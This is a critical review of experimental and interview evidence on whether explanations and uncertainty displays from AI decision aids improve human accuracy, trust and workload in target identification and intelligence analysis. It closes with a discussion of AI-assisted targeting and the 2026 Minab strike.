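The experiment on reasons was too small to detect a gain of 0.27 reliably, so explanations might have helped by the same amount. We therefore can't conclude that information helps and reasons don't. The same caution applies to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, in which confidence labels didn't help students choose vehicles. Pharmer and colleagues also found no benefit from showing confidence estimates in their simulation of collision avoidance at sea.

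The uncertainty figures had an unusual origin. For each case, Marusich and colleagues made 100 slightly altered copies and recorded the probability the AI gave for each. Because they knew the true answers, they could check these probabilities with the Brier score,

B = (1/n) Σ (y − pᵢ)²

where y is 1 or 0 depending on the true answer, pᵢ is the AI's probability that the answer is 1 for copy i, and n is 100. Lower scores are better. They found that a score of about 0.25 separated the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones almost perfectly, and took this as evidence that the uncertainty figures were good.

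The arithmetic nearly guarantees that separation. When the AI predicts correctly, it has given the true answer a probability above 0.5, so the gap between y and p is less than 0.5 and its square is less than 0.25. The separation therefore doesn't show that the AI was less confident when it was wrong, which a person needs to know before overruling it. The gain in accuracy is better evidence that the figures were useful. Marusich and colleagues also used the true answers to choose between methods of estimating uncertainty, and they warn that their approach isn't designed for real use, where nobody knows the answers in advance.

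In a follow-up, 600 people saw the uncertainty as a needle on a scale or as a set of dots, and as a single value or a range. Neither choice significantly affected accuracy, time or how well confidence matched accuracy.

### When people know no more than the AI

Hardly anyone in these experiments did better than the AI they were using. The table shows how many did.

| Experiment | Prediction alone | With explanation or uncertainty |
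|---|---|---|
| Alufaisan and colleagues, income | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Alufaisan and colleagues, reoffending | 10 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Marusich and colleagues, first experiment | 2 of 150 | 7 of 148 |
| Marusich and colleagues, follow-up | Not tested | 34 of 600 |

The differences between the columns could be due to chance, including the drop from 10 to 3 (p ≈ 0.07 by Fisher's exact test). But the numbers are low overall, which means most people would have done at least as well by copying the AI every time. In a task like this, a display can raise accuracy just by discouraging people from overruling the AI.

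Giving people and software identical facts isolates the effect of the explanation, but it also excludes the situation in which explanations have helped most. In the US Army's convoy experiment, people had read messages that RoboLeader had not taken into account. Marusich and colleagues likewise expect people to add the most when they have information the algorithm lacks.

A stronger test would give everyone an extra source that the aid cannot use, such as a second sensor. One group would see the aid's answer and its facts, and another would see the same answer with the same facts marked as reasons for it. If the marking helped people spot conflicts between the aid's reasons and the second sensor, the benefit would come from the explanation rather than from extra information.

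### An experiment on diagnosing faults

Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) found a more favourable result in *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*. Thirty people diagnosed anomalies with help from an AI agent. The researchers randomly assigned each person to an agent of high, medium or low accuracy, and everyone did one session with explanations and one without. People performed better with explanations, trusted the agent more, were more confident, and reported better awareness of the situation.

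An explanation of a fault will probably mention the readings that point to it, so people don't have to look for those readings themselves. If these explanations included such readings, the improvement may have come from the readings rather than the agent's reasoning.

Explanations raised trust in the agent. The agent's accuracy affected performance, workload and confidence, but had no significant effect on trust. If trust responds to explanations but not to accuracy, it is poorly calibrated. However, the experiment was much better at detecting the effect of explanations, because each person worked both with and without them. There were only about ten people at each level of accuracy, so a comparison of two levels would reliably detect only differences of about 1.25 standard deviations or more.

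### What the pooled evidence shows

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed experiments published in English between January 2000 and January 2021. To qualify, an experiment had to compare degrees of transparency in a safety-critical setting and measure situation awareness, workload or performance. They excluded experiments that measured only trust. The search returned 1,575 different articles, of which 17 qualified, the oldest from 2014. About half concerned military tasks. Twelve of the 17 used people without expertise in the task, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176.

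The studies closest to target identification are the six in which people responded to an aid's proposals. In three of these, people with a more transparent aid made better use of correct proposals and rejected more incorrect ones. None of the six found a change in workload. Some reported faster responses, one reported slower responses and another found no difference in speed.

The review found no study in which transparency made decisions less accurate. This is hard to reconcile with the 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, which is in the review's reference list. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, that experiment found lower sensitivity with more transparency. Because many studies reported too few statistics, Van de Merwe and colleagues had to compare the direction of results instead of averaging their size, which gives a tiny experiment as much weight as a large one.

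Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) combined effect sizes from 81 studies in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*. According to Pharmer and colleagues' summary, transparency produced a large gain in accuracy and a medium gain in speed. It also improved situation awareness and made people depend more on the automation.

That is the strongest pooled result in favour of transparency, but it can't show whether the explanation or the extra information was responsible. It covered several forms of transparency, including the raw data behind the advice, the aid's confidence in its advice, and instructions on how the aid works. Raw data can help even people who ignore the advice. Some of the accuracy could also come from people relying more on good aids.

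In another, less favourable meta-analysis, *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi could not conclude from ten studies that transparency improves task performance on average. Transparency may still have an effect, because ten varied studies can leave the average very uncertain. The wider project covered 46 experiments, and slides by Rajabiyazdi (2023) show that 38 of them measured trust but only 30 measured performance.

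Even the effect on trust is unsettled. Two experiments from the Australian group used similar vehicle-selection tasks but had different results. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that more transparency raised trust, but *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* found no such increase.

### Why findings on workload conflict

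Only two of the 17 experiments in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues found that transparency raised workload. The others that reported results found a reduction or no change. These results differ partly because people had to do different things with the displays.

Written explanations can add to workload because people have to read them. In one of the two experiments that found an increase in workload, people supervised a robot that explained its actions in writing as it navigated a track. Their overall workload rose mainly because they rated *physical* demand higher, which the researchers attributed to the additional reading. Graphics can have the opposite effect. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports faster decisions and lower workload with a more transparent display, and suggests that its icons and graphics were easier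 to use than the text in earlier studies.

Where the information appears may matter too. The review describes three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear plant operators. In two, operators reported less workload when the displays had several additions, including information about the automation's activity placed next to the equipment it controlled. In the other, separate screens described automation that ran the whole plant. Workload didn't change, but operators detected fewer deviations in the plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the screens drew attention away from the plant itself.

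Researchers also measure workload in different ways. The other experiment that found an increase in workload tracked people's eyes and found that they looked longer at each point on a fuller display. That may reflect harder mental work or just more to look at. Another eye-tracking study found no such change.

Training and familiarity with the task could also keep workload down. *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* reports a later experiment by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues in which 34 professional navigators interpreted information from a system for avoiding collisions and groundings at sea. With more transparency they understood the situation better, and their workload did not rise. The experiment had no untrained group for comparison, so the navigators' experience may not be why their workload did not rise.

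### Sixty-eight studies of heatmaps

The human-factors reviews cover many aids that experimenters scripted. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) instead covers 68 studies, all using heatmaps produced from real neural networks rather than simulated ones. The studies had to measure performance, such as accuracy, time or agreement with the AI, and not just opinions of the heatmap. Müller set no minimum standard for sample size or statistical testing.

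Heatmaps sometimes improved performance, but they often made no difference and sometimes did harm. The method used to generate them mattered surprisingly little, and less than the task. In some studies, people judged the AI itself, for example by predicting its answer or detecting a bias in it. In others, they classified images with the AI's help, as an imagery analyst would. Heatmaps helped less often when people classified images, and usually only when the AI was right. When people judged the AI, heatmaps usually helped only when it was wrong.

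A developer might therefore use heatmaps to find a classifier's faults during testing, while an analyst using the same heatmaps might still miss its mistakes. The pattern for analysts matches the results for Chan's ships and for the students choosing vehicles.

The results also depended heavily on what researchers compared heatmaps with. Some compared them with the AI's answer alone, others with a different type of explanation or random guessing. The comparison also mattered in a 2022 review by Schemmer and colleagues, which covered many kinds of explanation. According to Müller, the review found that people did better with an explained AI than with no AI, but no better than with an AI that gave no explanation.

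In a 2023 review that Müller also describes, Fok and Weld proposed that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. A heatmap alone may not let people do this, as happened with the scarves in the hotel experiment. A reference image beside it could show an analyst what a vehicle's turret should look like, and the heatmap could show which part of the image to compare.

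## How closely do the experiments resemble real operations?

Most people in these experiments learned their task on the day they were tested, while professional imagery analysts have years of practice. If novices and professionals handle advice differently, the results may be a poor guide to how a display would affect an analyst or a pilot.

### Novices and professionals

*Effects of Professional Visual Search Experience on Domain-General and Domain-Specific Visual Cognition* (Matzen, Haass and colleagues) reports a 2015 experiment that measured how far the two groups differ on SAR images. It took place at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government weapons and security laboratory. The participants were eight professional SAR analysts, eight employees (mostly radar engineers) who worked with SAR images but didn't search them for a living, and eight novices. Each person had up to 45 seconds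 to search each of 20 pairs of images for the kinds of target the analysts look for at work. One image in each pair showed a scene and the other showed what had changed there. Half of the pairs contained a target. Participants got no feedback on their answers.

| Group | Correct answers | Seconds per pair | Seconds before first looking at the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 56.9% | 22.4 | 5.3 |
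| Engineers and similar staff | 70.0% | 14.5 | 3.0 |
| Professional analysts | 74.4% | 9.5 | 2.1 |

The novices did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The analysts were significantly more accurate than the novices and significantly faster than both the engineers and the novices. The engineers' lead over the novices in accuracy is borderline, because the t value of 2.14 is just below the 2.145 needed for significance in a two-sided test.

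Nobody in this experiment had a decision aid, so it is evidence about expertise, not explanations. It suggests that experiments with novices exaggerate the value of an aid's answer. Someone who accepted every answer from an 80%-reliable aid would score 23 points higher than the novices did on their own, but less than 6 points higher than the analysts did.

For explanations, the bias may be in the opposite direction. If the aid's errors are unrelated to the person's, an 80%-reliable aid is wrong in only about 25% of its disagreements with these novices, so they should nearly always accept its answer. It is wrong in about 42% of its disagreements with analysts, which is close enough to even that a good explanation could often determine which answer they should choose. In practice, people and software probably make errors on some of the same images, which would lower both percentages.

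Explanations can also save professionals less time, because they already search faster than novices. The fullest display in the vehicle experiment added 3.8 seconds per image. The same delay would lengthen a novice's search in the Sandia task by 17% and an analyst's by 40%. But the delay might be shorter for analysts, since Chung and Wark's review found that uncertainty slowed inexperienced users but not experienced ones.

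Even participants who know the job may be unfamiliar with the display. In one of the Australian experiments, students benefited from a transparent display only after practice, so short experiments may understate how much explanations can help people who use them every day.

An experiment can recruit professionals and still miss their expertise if the task doesn't use it. Matzen and colleagues also had people search for a letter T among similar shapes. The analysts were faster than the novices but no more accurate (83.0% and 83.3%), and the groups did not differ significantly in mental rotation or spatial memory. Most of the analysts' advantage appeared only with radar images, so an abstract task would have missed it. The experiment in which US Army aviators handled four tasks at once on a computer may have missed their expertise in the same way.

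### An F-16 simulator with an unrealistic aid

An experiment in a realistic cockpit may still test an unrealistic aid. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) put 14 military pilots, who averaged about 1,600 flight hours, and 14 people with little or no flying experience in a high-fidelity F-16 simulator. The study was funded by CAE USA, the simulation and training company that employs Scielzo and Lin.

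In each of four missions against enemy air defences, participants commanded four uncrewed aircraft and had up to 15 minutes to decide which of five radar tracks were real targets and which were decoys. A tablet in the cockpit showed a confidence score for each track, based on the uncrewed aircraft's combined sensor data. A score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack.

Participants also had a kind of explanation, because they could open the data from each aircraft to check the combined score. But everyone had that option in every mission, so the experiment can't show whether it helped. Scielzo and Lin varied the accuracy of the scores instead. They also varied workload by turning some fishing boats hostile, though they suspect this wasn't demanding enough.

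Average trust was 3.82 out of 5 in the two missions where most recommendations were right, and 2.37 in the two where most were wrong. People also followed more recommendations and identified more tracks correctly when the aid was mostly right. So trust followed reliability, but the experiment made reliability easy to judge. After each decision, participants received a report that told them whether they had been right. According to the paper's text, the aid was also right on only 10 of the 20 tracks. A table in the paper gives a different schedule for two missions, but the trust ratings fit the text better. An operator in the field would use a much more reliable aid and would have to notice a much smaller change, perhaps from 95% to 85%, usually without prompt reports.

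Scielzo and Lin conclude that the first few recommendations in a mission determine people's trust, and that later changes in accuracy made no significant difference. Their averages can't confirm this, because each includes the ratings people gave before the accuracy changed.

The study also does not show whether novices can stand in for pilots. The pilots said they were generally more willing to trust technology (3.96 out of 5, compared with 3.58 for the novices), but they were also 17 years older on average. Scielzo and Lin do not report whether one group identified tracks more accurately than the other.

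### How often the aid is wrong, and how people find out

Experimenters make wrong advice common because they otherwise couldn't measure how people handle it. Chan's participants saw six errors in every 20 ships. With an aid that is right 98% of the time, they would have needed about 300 ships to see as many. People who see an error every few minutes have good reason to keep checking, but an operator who hasn't seen one for weeks may stop. If so, experiments overstate how often operators would catch wrong advice. The 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues supports this, since transparency helped people reject wrong advice only when they knew the aid was less reliable.

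Experimenters also write errors that participants can detect. In the ship, convoy and vehicle-selection experiments, the information that exposed the error was always available, on the screen or in a recent message. That is fair, because nobody can be expected to catch an error that leaves no trace, but in real operations this information may be missing. A blurred image may mislead both the classifier and the analyst. One out-of-date database can also make many answers wrong in the same way, so that they appear to confirm each other. Both problems should make real errors harder to catch than scripted ones, with or without an explanation.

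Targets are also much more common in experiments than in real operations. Half of Sandia's image pairs contained one, and every image in the Scud experiment did. Suppose an aid flags 90% of the images that contain a target and 5% of those that don't. In an experiment where half the images contain a target, 95% of its flags are right. If only 10 images in 10,000 contain one, the aid flags 9 of them along with about 500 empty images, so fewer than 2% of its flags are right. An explanation that makes people readier to accept a flag would therefore do very well in the experiment but cause harm in the field. The experiment would also show almost no benefit from an explanation that helps people dismiss false flags quickly, even though analysts might need that kind most.

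Feedback also differs between the experiments and real operations. The students who chose uninhabited vehicles learned after every mission whether they and the aid had been right. Such feedback lets people discover how reliable an aid is and what its explanations look like when it's wrong. Without it, people would probably calibrate their trust less well than in the experiments and benefit more from a display that states the aid's reliability. The Canadian research on infantry aids supports this, because participants struggled to estimate reliability for themselves.

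### Stakes and fatigue

No lives are at stake in a simulation, which could bias the results in either direction. An operator who is responsible for lives may study an explanation more carefully than a student does, or may defer to the aid to avoid carrying the blame alone. The closest evidence comes from the experiment with the calculator, where people no longer took extra time over high-risk decisions when the display was more transparent. This suggests that transparency might make people less careful when more is at stake, although the risk in that experiment was simulated.

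Tired people probably read less, so experiments with rested participants should overstate the benefit of anything that takes effort to read. None of the experiments tested this. Gardony and colleagues removed the blocks of trials in which soldiers seemed drowsy, which made the comparison of displays cleaner but less representative of night duty, when soldiers are often drowsy.

### What intelligence analysts want explained

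Experimenters usually explain one of an AI tool's answers at a time, but people who work in intelligence often want to understand the tool itself. *Trustable AI* (Dorton and Harper, 2021) reports early findings from interviews in which people with intelligence experience described an event that had made them gain or lose trust in an AI tool. Nine of the stories came from naval intelligence, four about gaining trust and five about losing it.

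Whether people could understand the tool was a factor in eight of the nine stories, including all five about losing trust. A ship's captain didn't know whether it was safe to override a tool's navigation advice, because nobody understood how the tool had produced it. Search-and-rescue planners couldn't find the errors in another tool's output because they didn't know the theory behind it. By contrast, a collector of signals intelligence knew one tool's strengths and weaknesses well enough to use it for alerts but not for classification, and was happy with it.

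These people wanted to know how a tool works and where it fails, which they could learn before using it. Such preparation resembles the briefing that helped people in Pharmer and colleagues' simulation, and carries the same risk of making users too lenient towards a bad aid.

The interviews can't show that explanations improve decisions. There are only nine stories, and Dorton and Harper asked for events that had changed people's trust, not for a typical day's work. They also put understanding, explanation and feedback in a single category, so a story in that category may not involve anything like the displays in the experiments. Their main paper, *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work* (2022), covers more incidents, and explainability and the AI's performance were the most prominent factors in them. Most incidents involved at least two factors, so better explanations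 alone might not have changed the outcome.

Trust also depended on things that no display in the experiments showed. Dorton (2022), in *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, re-examined the same 30 incidents and counted 27 ways in which other people's dealings with a tool had affected someone's trust in it. Seventeen arose before the person had used the tool. Ten of these concerned whether intelligence staff had helped to develop it, and the other seven concerned the quality of the data that people had fed into it. One participant distrusted a model because the analysts who labelled its training data had not been allowed to answer "I don't know", which an explanation beside each of the model's answers would not have revealed.

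Two people lost trust because their colleagues had come to depend on the AI and could no longer spot its mistakes. Skills fade over months, so a two-hour experiment can't detect the decline and may overstate how well operators will check an aid after a year of using it.

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, published a study of human–machine teaming in intelligence analysis in 2022. According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, the study also found that a data scientist needs a different explanation from an analyst or an oversight body, and it recommended fitting explanations to the reader's expertise. Experimenters typically give everyone the same display. The study found that technical explanations tended to focus on mathematics, as did the table of model scores that Hood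 showed to imagery analysts. The researchers also wanted analysts to help test prototypes, because how people handle a model's output depends heavily on their working environment.

Much intelligence work also differs from accepting or rejecting a label. *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College publication, contrasts software that identifies enemy vehicles with generative AI that helps to analyse intelligence or plan operations. Operators can, at least in principle, check whether the software identified a vehicle correctly. A written assessment of an enemy's intentions is much harder to check, and the experiments on identifying targets provide little evidence about what would help analysts do so.

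What analysts ask for may not help them decide, as Chung and Wark warned about preferred displays. Their preferences could still matter, because operators may be free to ignore a tool that experiment participants have to keep on the screen. According to MITRE's *Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering* (2023), people refuse or work around tools they distrust, however well the tools perform. MITRE cites Dorton and Harper's research to support this claim, so it isn't independent of the interviews. An explanation that persuades analysts to use a good aid they would otherwise have ignored is useful even if an experiment finds no gain in accuracy.

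### Who sees the explanation, and who decides?

In most experiments, one person sees the aid's answer and makes the final decision. In one of Dorton and Harper's stories, the officer making the decision heard the software's answer from someone else. An aircraft carrier was training off the coast of Virginia when a junior sailor reported a dangerous aerial threat to the tactical action officer. The officer nearly sent the crew to battle stations, then realised from the ship's location, the range and other intelligence that the threat couldn't be there. The software was set to label each contact as the most dangerous thing it could not rule out. The sailor didn't know this, and nothing on the display explained it.

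An experiment with only the sailor would have recorded the sailor accepting a wrong answer. The officer caught the mistake using information from outside the display, as Chan's participants did with their own ship's radar. But the officer also lost trust in the whole section, an effect that experiments don't measure. The section took nearly half the deployment to regain that trust, and the officer might have hesitated if it had reported a real threat in the meantime.

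A chain of command can catch more errors than one person, but only if people check independently. Suppose each of two people would catch three out of four wrong identifications. If both examine the evidence independently, one error in 16 gets past them. If the second person sees only the first person's conclusion and accepts it, one in four gets past them. Single-person experiments therefore overstate the harm from wrong advice when real checks are independent, and may understate it when everyone assumes that somebody else has checked.

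Explanations can also be dropped as reports pass up the chain of command. A sailor who reads "hostile, 65%" may report only "hostile". In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) studied the top of such a reporting chain, where ministers and senior officials receive intelligence produced partly with AI. The UK's Joint Intelligence Organisation and the intelligence agency GCHQ commissioned the research, which took seven months and included interviews, focus groups and an exercise with senior officials.

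Those officials wanted assurance that the AI system performed well and was secure. They trusted AI more to identify events than to determine their causes, and were more willing to accept its findings when non-AI sources supported them. Hughes and colleagues recommend giving decision-makers an assessment that non-specialists can follow, with technical details available on request, and agreeing on standard terms for describing the AI's limitations. They also suggest a short expert briefing before high-stakes decisions.

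Most of the displays in the experiments give the aid's own reasons or confidence rather than corroboration. Four of Dorton's 27 cases also involved someone outside the tool confirming or disputing its answer. An experiment could give some people the aid's reasons and others a second opinion from a separate source, then compare how many errors each group caught.

### Opponents who deceive

The F-16 missions included decoys, but the experimenter decided which ones would fool the aid. A real opponent studies what the aid looks for and then chooses how to deceive it. Dorton and Harper note that potential adversaries know AI can be deceived, and that researchers had not adequately addressed the problem.

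Deception would probably make several kinds of explanation less useful than they appear in experiments. If an enemy builds a dummy tank to resemble a real one, reference images will match it and a heatmap will highlight a convincing gun barrel. The confidence figure may also be high, so the operator gets no warning that the answer is doubtful. Evidence from a different sensor, such as an infrared image showing no engine heat, would do more to expose the dummy. This is inference, because none of the experiments included an opponent who was trying to fool the aid.

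### The tempo of targeting with Maven

Experiments on target identification usually allow seconds per decision. Intelligence analysis can take far longer, and one person Dorton quotes described needing a month or more to establish the right answer. Targeting in a large air campaign falls somewhere in between, but its actual pace is hard to determine.

The US and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. They had help from the Maven Smart System, Palantir's AI-enabled software for intelligence and command. The total reached 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor's Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

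A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, about as long as the Patriot crew had in 2003, but we can't tell from that rate how long each decision took. If 50 teams had worked in parallel, each could have spent 72 minutes on each of its targets. Planners may also have chosen many of the targets long before the war. The pace fell to an average of about 400 a day over the rest of the month, which is consistent with the first day's strikes coming from a prepared list, though there could be other reasons.

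Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told Newsweek that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review the intelligence behind a target, and that mistakes will follow. His judgement deserves some weight, but he gave no figure for how long they have. If operators have only a minute or two, experiments with short written reasons are a reasonable guide. If they have an hour, they could use much fuller explanations, and experiments with deadlines of a few seconds are a poor guide.

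On the first day of the war, a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, by Newsweek's count. The causes remain disputed, and the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November 2026. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, while the retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision (both cited in EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026).

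The aftermath also shows that feedback can arrive more slowly in real operations than in the F-16 simulator, where pilots got a report after every decision. In mid-July, more than four months after the strike, military leaders had not ordered a standard review of the intelligence behind it, according to three sources quoted in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards.

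According to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), the basic problem was that the site had changed but the military's record of it had not been adequately updated. If that is right, an explanation that cited the record would only have repeated the mistake. An operator would have needed to know the record's age or to see a recent image of the site.

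The US Army's convoy experiment came closest to testing a display of this kind. People accepted more of RoboLeader's wrong suggestions when the display showed the age of the information along with the reasons. A recent image could have shown them whether anything had changed, if they had one and had time to look at it.
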